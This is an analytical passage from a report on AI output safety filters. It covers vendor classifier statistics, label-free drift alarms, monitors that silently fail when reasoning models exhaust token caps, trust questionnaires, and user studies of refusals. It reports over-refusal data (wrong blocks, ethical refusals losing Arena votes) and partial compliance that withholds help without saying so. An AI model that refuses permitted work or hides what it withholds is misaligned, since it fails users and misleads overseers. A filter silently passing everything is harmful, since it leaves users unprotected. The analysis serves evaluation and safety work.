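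Complaints are good evidence that wrong blocks exist and of what kind they are, but poor evidence of how common they are, since satisfied users rarely write in. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues similarly said that pop-up surveys tend to draw answers only from unhappy users. A user who wanted a dangerous answer and got one also will not report it, so an operator who tunes a filter mainly on user feedback will tend to loosen it.

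#### Recall without false positives, then the reverse

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often. The 99% figure measures recall only for that one known technique.

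In August, Anthropic reported that it had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier to permit more harmless uses and had retrained it. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic gave no figure for recall. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

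The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier improves safety, because it counts both correct and mistaken fallbacks. If the old classifier caught 10,000 biology requests, 200 of them dangerous, and the new one catches 1,500, the drop is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 200 dangerous requests or none of them.

| | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests caught | Total |
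|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| New classifier, nothing lost | 200 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| New classifier, half the dangerous requests lost | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

Both versions of the new classifier cut fallbacks by 85%, but Anthropic could have achieved the same cut by ignoring 85% of the old classifier's alarms at random. The old classifier blocked almost everything about biology, so a large cut with little loss of recall is quite plausible, and the change surely helped people with questions about their lab results. To know whether the safeguard still works, though, readers need the recall of both classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, with separate figures for clearly harmful and dual-use content.

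In September the company released Fable 5.1, and Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. That drop probably reflects the August improvement again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The reported fall of roughly 60% in cybersecurity interventions may come partly from a more permissive policy rather than a more accurate classifier, because Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

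The meaning of "false positive" also seems to have changed. In August the company counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. The September card defines the term as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which would exclude requests that the company deliberately blocks as a precaution. Comparing false positives before and after is only meaningful if the definition stays the same.

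### What OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card measures

Some figures come from real traffic but don't measure the effect of filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests on challenging examples from production data, built around cases where earlier models gave less than ideal replies. The score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policy. As with the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran the tests without its system-level safeguards, so the scores can't show what the filters add.

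In the card, OpenAI also forecasts how often the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would break its policies in ordinary traffic. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy. The forecast rose from 0.05% to 0.07% for sexual content and fell from 0.03% to 0.02% for mental health. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. It also tested for changes at a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one of these shifts could be due to chance.

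These forecasts, too, are for the model without filters, so they are useful as estimates of prevalence. At a prevalence of 8.6 per 100,000, the filter in the running example would make about 129 wrong blocks for every correct one. Running the production filters over the simulated replies would have measured the filters' effect on nearly representative traffic without exposing anybody to those replies.

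The card's one prominent figure on safeguards is that its cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than with earlier models. A tenfold rise could come from better detection, a lower threshold, a broader policy or more attacks, and "potentially harmful" activity includes the work of legitimate security staff. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users and lets them retry on a less capable model, but it gives no false positive rate or recall alongside the figure.

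In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, again compared models on challenging requests from production. It reported safer replies and fewer unnecessary refusals. Reporting both measures is an improvement, but the overview still compares models with each other rather than results with and without a filter.

### When a filter gets worse unnoticed

A good result in launch week may not last, because users change how they phrase things, attackers learn, and companies replace the base model. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier's accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without producing any error signal, because live traffic arrives without correct labels.

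Leong tested an alarm that needs no labels. It stores a reference set of the classifier's scores from normal traffic, then repeatedly compares it with the latest 100 or 200 scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of scores below any one value. If 70% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 40% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3. The alarm sounds when the statistic exceeds a limit set from simulated streams in which nothing changed.

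In 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the alarm detected 86.8% of the changes without going off on a matching stream that had no change. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 inputs on average. But the normal stream consisted of harmless prompts and the changed one mostly of harmful prompts, so the alarm was detecting a large shift in scores, which Leong says is different from detecting a loss of accuracy.

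A wave of crude attacks would raise scores and set off the alarm even if the filter caught every one. A new jailbreak that made harmful replies score like harmless ones could leave the score distribution unchanged while recall fell sharply. False alarms also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative data. Operators can reasonably use such an alarm to decide when to label an extra sample, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the filter still works.

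Leong also found a much cruder failure when testing reasoning models as monitors with a cap on the number of tokens they could produce. With a cap of 16 tokens, three of them (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned no valid score in 100 tries, because the reasoning used up the allowance. Software that reads an empty answer as a default score can pass everything while the filter appears to be running. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed about 2.5 times as many tokens for harmful prompts with an attack string attached as for simple harmless ones, so a check on harmless traffic alone could miss the fault.

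Operators can catch this kind of breakdown by counting replies that receive no valid score and by regularly sending known unsafe test replies through the live system. The test replies show within minutes whether blocking still works. They can't show whether the filter recognises recent unsafe replies, so people still need to label a fresh sample to check that.

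## How trust is defined and measured

Traffic logs can show what a filter blocked but not whether it makes people trust the system more, so researchers mostly ask users. A favourable answer can mean several things besides trust.

### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) note in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* that most research on trust in AI uses a definition Lee and See wrote for automation in 2004. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers and companies often measure one of four related things instead.

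| Notion | What it describes | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user's attitude towards the system | Questionnaires |
| Trustworthiness | How far the system deserves that attitude | Error rates |
| Reliance | What the user does with the output | Advice followed, checks skipped |
| Satisfaction | How much the user liked the experience | Ratings |
| Willingness to use again | Whether the user would come back | Stated plans, return visits |

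*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 chatbot users, mostly students, found that frequent use and satisfaction were much more common than trust. Of those surveyed, 91% used a chatbot at least weekly and 78% were satisfied, but only 37% agreed with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers". Two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, and there was almost no correlation (0.01) between trusting the answers and checking them. A company that tracked only satisfaction and return visits would have wrongly concluded that most of these users trusted its product. The survey didn't measure how accurate the chatbots were, so it can't show whether the users' caution was warranted.

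### When more trust makes things worse

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions with a language model, on topics such as physics and probability. In one experiment, the model argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in the first four with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given and felt sure of.

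Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. Of those whose model had been right four times, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer in the fifth conversation, compared with 21% of those whose model had been wrong four times. Trusting the reliable model was reasonable, given its record, but it made people more likely to accept a mistake. Among participants who got no feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable model and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could be due to chance. These participants had agreed with the unreliable model less often in the first four conversations, but since nobody confirmed that it was wrong, they were no warier of it in the fifth.

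A filter can remove some of the evidence that makes users wary. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are bad, 4 of them obviously and 6 in ways that users would find only by checking. Users ignore the obvious failures, but seeing them prompts users to check half of all answers, so they act on 3 of the 6 subtle errors. If a filter removes the obvious failures, users may check only one answer in five and act on 4.8 of the subtle errors. The filter has then reduced unsafe output and raised trust, but users act on more wrong answers than before. These numbers are invented, but the feedback results of Jones and colleagues make the mechanism plausible.

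Trust can also help and hurt the same person. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, participants who trusted the system more were better at switching to its advice when they were wrong and it was right, but worse at keeping their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. The article says trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two behaviours. Its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so it seems to have reported correlations without squaring them.

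### How researchers build a trust questionnaire

Nobody can observe trust directly, so the makers of a questionnaire have to show that its answers reflect trust and not, say, liking. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) started from a definition that separates trust (expecting the advice to help and feeling comfortable with it) from distrust (expecting harm and feeling uneasy). A language model wrote 60 candidate statements, and an automatic procedure cut them to 28 by removing near-duplicates and statements that didn't group consistently. Ten experts then rated each statement's relevance, which narrowed the list to ten statements, and 30 lay people checked that the wording was clear.

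The researchers then tested the scale on 385 people in the UK. Each read a description of symptoms, decided whether to seek care, read AI advice, decided again and filled in the questionnaire. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose scores rise and fall together, found the two groups that the definition predicts. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements in a group, was 0.94 for trust, close to its maximum of 1. Statements that ask nearly the same question five times would also score high, so a high alpha doesn't show what they measure. To test whether the scale measures trust, the researchers checked that its scores correlated with older trust scales and only weakly with unrelated measures, such as the effort the task took.

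The hardest test of a trust score is whether it predicts what people do. Among the 146 participants whose first decision differed from the AI's advice, the new scale's score had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to that advice, compared with 0.24 for the most widely used older scale. Kopka and colleagues count this as an advantage of the new scale, but the difference could be due to chance. If the two scales are as closely related in this subgroup as in the whole sample, the p-value for the difference is about 0.09. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after deciding, so those who had just followed the advice had a reason to say they trusted it.

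### Two scales put to the test

The older scale in that comparison, by Jian and colleagues (2000), has 12 statements and comes from research on automation. Researchers often replace "the system" with "the AI" and assume that the scale still works. Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption and also evaluated an eight-statement scale that Hoffman and colleagues proposed for AI in 2023.

The study included 1,485 people in the US, and its analysis was registered in advance. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, while the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in both scales after each video.

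| | Jian's scale | Hoffman's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Does a single trust score fit the answers? | No, trust and distrust form separate groups | Yes |
| Statements that failed | "I am wary of the AI" (item 4) and "I am familiar with the AI" (item 12) | None |
| Mean trust in the good and the failing chatbot | 4.53 and 1.78 out of 7 | 3.55 and 1.73 out of 5 |
| Recommended use | Two scores, without items 4 and 12 | One average |

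Item 4 was about as closely tied to the trust statements as to the distrust statements. Item 12 had little in common with either group, which makes sense because people can know a system well and still distrust it. Even without these two items, Jian's scale fitted the answers poorly in three of the four scenarios. Many studies reverse its negative statements and average all 12, which Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against. The distinction between trust and distrust could matter a great deal for a filter, because removing offensive replies might reduce distrust without giving anyone a reason to trust the answers, and a combined score would hide the difference.

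Both scales distinguished the good systems from the failing ones, but the failures were absurd. On Hoffman's scale, the two chatbots' scores were more than two standard deviations apart, so the result doesn't show that the scale could detect the far smaller change a filter is likely to cause.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, judged Jian's scale more favourably. They also found two groups of statements, and items 4 and 12 again gave odd results, but they judged the overall score usable. They point out that the two groups might be an artefact of the negative wording. They validated a three-statement version as well, on whether the user is confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. This version is short enough to repeat after every session, but it doesn't measure distrust.

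Some newer scales measure more specific kinds of trust. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) presents a six-statement index for language models, tested on 1,000 people in the US. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* covers feelings of attachment and recognition, using a sample of university students. For a study of filters, Hoffman's scale seems the safest choice for measuring trust, along with Jian's four remaining distrust statements.

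### Asking people or watching them

The case for measuring behaviour is that people come to harm through what they do, and questionnaires can miss changes in behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated aid became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. The first group came to follow it more and the second less, but the trust they reported did not change. What people say about a tool can also conflict with how much they use it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's invented facts and weak mathematics but relied on it heavily.

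Asking people what they intend to do is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In the studies by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included trust scores explained at least 70% of the variation in people's stated intention to use a system they had read about. In the health study, trust explained about 12% of the variation in whether people switched to the advice. The settings differ, but questions about intentions probably measure largely the same attitude as questions about trust.

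The argument for measuring trust with questionnaires is that behaviour has many other causes. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a computer's security with a chatbot's help. In the last two of five tasks, the chatbot gave bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. According to the logs, eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. This is direct evidence of reliance, though from a tiny sample. But the participants had no internet access, and the task descriptions told them to ask the chatbot and act on its advice, so they may have followed advice they didn't believe, as the paper's title suggests.

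Other behavioural measures have similar problems:

- Checking an answer may be a habit, as it seems to be for many of the users in Pyae's survey. It is also hard to observe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records leave users' beliefs and later decisions largely hidden, so someone who checks a fact in another browser tab can look as trusting as someone who doesn't.
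- Paying for a product depends on income, price and features such as speed. An experimenter can get a cleaner measure by giving participants a small budget and letting them buy a second opinion on any answer. Those who trust the assistant should buy fewer.

Even a clear correlation between the two kinds of measure can mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.43 between trust and following the AI's recommendation across all participants. But in the three conditions it reports separately, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall figure may therefore reflect differences between the conditions rather than a tendency for more trusting people to follow the AI more.

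How researchers score behaviour matters as well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which rises if people blindly follow an accurate system. Two ratios are more informative:

- Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right
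- Relative self-reliance = own correct answers kept / cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong

A user who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second. Both ratios require users to commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but people seldom do it before asking a chatbot, and answering first may change how they judge the advice.

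A study of a filter should use both questionnaires and measures of behaviour. Researchers need questionnaires to test the claim that users trust the system more, but they can only find out whether the extra trust helps users by observing what users do.

### A study of "this filter raises trust"

Researchers can separate the filter's effect on trust from the effect of announcing it by making two independent random assignments. Each participant uses an assistant with the filter on or off, and reads either that a safety filter checks the replies or nothing about it. The table gives invented average trust scores out of 5.

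| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Users read about a filter | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Users read nothing about it | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The filter itself raises trust by 0.1 points and the label raises it by 0.3. If a company announced the filter at launch and surveyed users before and after, it would see trust rise from 3.2 to 3.6 and might credit the filter with the whole increase.

Users who read about a filter that is switched off receive false information. Jones and colleagues handled a similar problem by stating in the consent form that the study involved some deception and explaining the deception afterwards. Researchers should switch off blocking only for mild violations, as in an experiment on live users.

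#### Realistic blocks and misses

The filter in the running example blocks 1.4% of replies, most of them wrongly, and cuts unsafe replies from 0.5% to 0.05%. If blocks and unsafe replies were spread evenly across users, 77% of participants with the filter would see at least one block in 100 replies. Only 39% of participants without the filter would see an unsafe reply, compared with 5% of those with it. Wrong blocks would therefore shape most people's experience of the filter.

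A study that showed only justified blocks, or gave everyone in the unfiltered group an unsafe reply, would favour the filter. If unsafe replies and wrong blocks are too rare in normal use for a short study, researchers can raise both rates by the same factor and report that they did so.

#### Repeated use

Single-session studies mostly measure the trust participants already had. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on language models tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of errors. A better study would run several sessions over a few weeks, with the three-statement scale after each session and the full scales at the end. Feedback on whether answers were correct should be about as frequent as it is for real users, because constant feedback would make participants unusually good at noticing errors.

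#### Calibrated trust

A study of calibration needs some tasks with known answers, and the assistant should be right on some of these and wrong on others, in the same proportions for every group. Paying participants for correct final answers gives them a financial stake in deciding when to follow the assistant. A simple measure of calibration is the share of right answers that participants follow minus the share of wrong answers they follow. Suppose people without the filter follow 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and people with it follow 90% and 65%. The filter has raised reliance, and probably trust, but it has lowered calibration from 40 percentage points to 25.

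#### A registered plan

Researchers who use two trust scales, a distrust score and several measures of reliance could easily find one that favours the filter. Before collecting data, they should register the main outcome, the comparison, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. A registered plan can still contain mistakes. Jones and colleagues had planned to compare the first and last conversations, then realised that the model argued for true answers more often in the first. They still reported the planned result and labelled the corrected comparison exploratory, so readers can tell which comparison they chose after collecting the data.

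#### How many people

Researchers usually express a difference in trust as d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. A study needs about 15.7 / d² people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the study has to detect | Medium (d = 0.5) | Small (d = 0.2) |
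|---|---|---|
| A difference between two groups | 64 per group, 128 in total | 393 per group, 786 in total |
| The filter's average effect in the four-group design | 32 per group, 128 in total | 197 per group, 788 in total |
| A filter effect that is larger by d among users who read about it | 126 per group, 504 in total | 785 per group, 3,140 in total |

The four-group design needs almost no extra participants to measure the filter's average effect, because it compares everyone who has the filter with everyone who doesn't. Testing whether the label changes the filter's effect (an interaction) takes about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. These numbers count only people who finish the study, so a study that lasts several weeks has to recruit more to allow for dropouts.

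On Hoffman's scale, where the standard deviation is about 0.8 points, a small effect is 0.16 points. The invented filter effect is even smaller, at 0.1 points, and detecting it would take about 1,000 people with the filter and 1,000 without. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants. Split into two groups, that is enough to detect an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations, so a typical study in this field could easily miss a small effect of a filter on trust, whether good or bad.

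## Experiments on users' reactions to blocked and refused answers

Published experiments that compare trust between users with and without an output filter are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from studies of refusals, which are relevant because a user who reads "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" usually can't tell whether the base model refused or a filter blocked its answer. But most of these studies measure satisfaction rather than trust, and some concern questions the system couldn't answer, not requests it shouldn't fulfil.

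### The wording of a refusal

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denying user requests. The baseline style was brief and gave no reason, and the others were factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and a second covered requests its policies prohibited. Participants found the baseline denials significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting denials.

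A filter's stock sentence is close to the style that did worst. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 2% of cases they received only an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request, which they call "a maximally bare refusal". When the models refused in their own words, most gave mainly ethical reasons, which blame the user in a way that a stock sentence does not. They analysed only the wording and tested no users.

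Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a wider range of replies on 480 people in the US. Each participant used four mock chatbots and rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840. The requests sounded neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five forms:

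- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which sounds cooperative but stays vague and gives nothing the user could act on
- full compliance

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the model again. They liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came second, and it lowered every positive rating by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The motive alone explained almost none of the variation in the ratings.

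The strongest predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants reported both in the same questionnaire. Someone annoyed by a reply will probably rate it as unhelpful and also say it wasn't what they expected. The comparison between the five forms doesn't have this problem, since the researchers controlled which form each person saw.

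Motive did matter in one respect, as people playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to a refusal than people playing a harmless one. If real misusers react the same way, some of the dissatisfaction a filter causes will come from the people it is meant to stop. A company that measures satisfaction should therefore try to separate blocked misusers from wrongly blocked users, because averaging over both would give a filter a higher score for letting misuse through.

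Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to keep users safe and satisfied. But it could easily damage trust, because the user isn't told that the model is withholding anything. Participants rated each reply immediately, before they could discover that the advice was useless. The protests over Anthropic's hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5 show how people can react when they find out. An output filter also can't produce partial compliance by itself, because it would have to send the request back to a model for a vaguer answer.

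The study did not include a trust scale, and the researchers could not check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles. Half the replies each participant saw were refusals of some kind, far more than most users would get from a filter.

### Refusals compared with wrong answers

Refusals sometimes replace bad answers, so a fair test should include both. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US participants 18 general-knowledge questions each, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written beforehand. Some answers were correct and others deliberately false. Participants in one group saw no refusals, those in two groups saw 2, and those in another two saw 4. In each pair of groups, one group's refusals included a reason, either that the system lacked relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

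Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated correct answers about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and answers of both kinds about 1.9 points higher than refusals. The table gives the average satisfaction with refusals.

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
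| 4 refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the improvement was small enough to be chance.

Participants often didn't know that an answer was false, so their satisfaction ratings don't show that people prefer falsehoods to honest refusals. They rated false answers only 0.82 points less accurate than correct ones. The average accuracy rating was 3.5 out of 5, so false answers must have scored about 3.1. Other evidence suggests that wrong answers can discourage people from using a chatbot far more than these satisfaction ratings imply. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of indicators of how reliable a chatbot's answers are, found that average willingness to use a chatbot again was 3.58 after correct answers and 1.76 after incorrect ones. That gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about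 half a standard deviation for satisfaction in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

#### The system as a whole

After the last question, participants rated the whole system on 13 statements, including whether it was trustworthy, believable and reliable. The average rating did not differ significantly between the five groups. Participants evidently disliked individual refusals but did not think much less of the system as a whole.

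This result is limited evidence about trust for two reasons. With 121 people in the group without refusals and 478 in the other groups, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small drop in the score. The score also combines trust with qualities such as being likable, friendly and efficient. Participants' answers to all 13 statements were correlated, which suggests that the score measures a general impression.

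Ratings also varied with participants' need for definite answers. Participants one standard deviation above the mean on this trait rated the system without refusals 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused. They were also worse than others at telling correct answers from false ones, so they may be among the users who most need a cautious system, even though they dislike it most.

#### Why the other answers seemed no more accurate

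Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people believe a system's other answers more when it sometimes declines, as they might if declining made it seem more careful. Participants rated the answers about equally accurate whether the system never refused, refused twice or refused four times.

The participants were right, because exactly half of the answers the system gave in every group were false. The researchers had replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers with refusals. The experiment therefore shows that refusals alone didn't make the other answers more credible. It can't show whether people would notice the better answers from a system that, like a good filter, refused mainly when it would have been wrong. To test that, the researchers could have replaced only false answers and told participants afterwards which answers were correct.

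*Know What Not To Know* (2023) comes closer to showing a benefit from withholding answers. Participants labelled phrases with help from one of three versions of a mock decision aid. For ambiguous phrases, the aid suggested correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. Compared with no suggestion, correct suggestions improved participants' performance by 7%, and wrong ones reduced it by 27%. Participants were largely unaware of how much the suggestions had influenced them. Ratings of the aid's competence and trustworthiness did not differ between the three versions. Withholding suggestions therefore protected people from bad advice but had no detectable effect on trust.

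### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts, whereas laboratory participants rate requests that researchers chose. Users see replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The categories include ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals; technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data; and disclaimers, which mention a concern but still attempt an answer.

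| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and relevance of both replies, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Ethical refusals did better when they were longer and when they stayed closer to the user's topic.

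Pasch suggests that users find ethical refusals moralising or paternalistic. That may be true, but the two kinds of refusal also answer different prompts, and his regressions don't adjust for this. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model has current data, the model that doesn't refuse will probably make up a number, so a refusal can easily win the comparison. If someone asks for a rude joke, the model that doesn't refuse gives the user what they wanted. Ethical refusals could therefore lose more often even if nobody minded their tone. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving different reasons for refusing the same request.

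The setting also exaggerates how much a refusal puts users off, because an Arena voter sees it next to another model's reply, while a product's user normally sees only the refusal. Users can switch to a competitor, though. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same platform to model how people choose between AI models. They estimate that strict moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. If so, some of the misuse that a filter blocks in one product moves to another, but the company's own logs would count it as prevented.

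Users were somewhat more forgiving when the request was clearly risky. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt in 30% of the ethical refusals. The unflagged prompts included lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. This is reasonable evidence that wrong blocks annoy people more than justified ones, but even refusals of flagged prompts lost about four times as often as they won.

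### People who went looking for problems

People who try and fail to misuse a chatbot might come away with a higher opinion of it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to test whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday use of AI, and could flag any problems. They often didn't find the problems they expected.

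On average, people rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after the session than before, whether or not they had noticed a problem. Even initially sceptical participants could change their minds quickly. The researchers say this is because people judge a chatbot by surface cues, especially how well it performs and how useful it seems.

The rise in trust is weak evidence that safeguards increase trust, because the researchers did not compare a chatbot that had safeguards with one that did not. An ordinary helpful conversation might have had the same effect. People who had found a problem also came away more trusting, which is good evidence that a short session can raise trust for poor reasons. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, a study would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without them and let both groups test it for the same length of time.

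The findings also suggest how a filter could lead users to trust a chatbot too broadly. A user might check that the chatbot won't give out a bomb recipe and then overlook its subtler social biases, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an article about the study. The refusal shows only that the chatbot blocks one obvious kind of request. If the user then relies more on its medical or financial advice, they are trusting it more in areas where the filter may do nothing.

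### The gap between refusals and filters

Most of these studies were not designed to evaluate filters, so it is not a flaw that they do not answer the main question. The table shows what each would need to support a claim that a filter changes trust.

| Study | What differed between the replies or groups | Main outcome | Missing for a claim about filters and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wester and colleagues | Style of denial | Frustration, usefulness, appropriateness, relevance | Trust as a main outcome |
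| Zheng and colleagues | Form of reply and assigned motive | Satisfaction, frustration, willingness to use again | A trust scale and a realistic rate of refusals |
| Nahar and colleagues | Number of refusals and whether they gave a reason | Satisfaction, perceived accuracy, general impression | Harmful content and a separate trust score |
| Pasch | Replies that models happened to give | Votes between two replies | Random assignment and a measure of trust |
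| Tolsdorf and colleagues | Ratings before and after probing | Perceived trustworthiness | A group whose chatbot had no safeguards |

*Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, Kay and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with 30 people that compared two filters for toxic language in a model's output, one with a fixed threshold and one with a threshold users could set. The study was motivated by the concern that toxicity filters can block marginalised people's own use of reclaimed slurs. The adjustable filter was more usable. Because both versions filtered the output, the comparison shows the value of giving users control over a filter but not the value of having one.

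*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) makes the right comparison but has no human users. It tests an assistant that handles tasks such as writing to landlords and removal companies, with its guardrails on and off, and a language model plays the user. With the guardrails on, the assistant still tries to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail holds each message until the user approves it. The paper presents these results under the heading "Trust", but it counts violations, so a lower count is evidence that the system is trustworthy, not that users trust it.

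#### How often people see a refusal

Among participants who saw any refusals, refusals made up 11% or 22% of replies in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues and half of replies in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The filter in the running example blocks 1.4% of replies, so its effect on average satisfaction would be tiny.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group that saw two refusals with reasons. Replacing 2 of 18 ordinary ratings with the 1.91 that people gave those refusals would lower the average to 3.22, so the refusals account for nearly the whole drop, and people were no less satisfied with the other answers. As a rough estimate, if 1.4% of replies were unexplained refusals rated 1.23, the average would fall by about 0.03 points. Judging by how much people's averages varied in the experiment, a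 study would need roughly 7,000 people in each group to detect a drop that small.

This calculation assumes that filters block all users equally often, which they don't. A biologist using Claude Fable 5 at launch could get more refusals in an afternoon than any participant in these experiments, so the laboratory rates may be too low for such users.

#### Harm that nobody sees

Participants in these refusal studies never see the harmful reply that the refusal prevented. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment and in most of Pasch's examples, users don't get what they asked for and see no benefit from the refusal. If anyone benefits, it is usually someone else, such as the target of an offensive joke.

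Output filters also catch replies that the user never wanted. Suppose someone asks for advice after a breakup and the model's answer encourages self-harm. The filter replaces the answer with a stock sentence. The block was correct, but it looks like a mistake to the user, who asked an innocent question. Users may therefore give a filter the least credit when it protects them most directly, unless the message explains what happened. That explanation could also lower trust in the base model by revealing what it had generated.

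### Whether refusals cost trust or earn it

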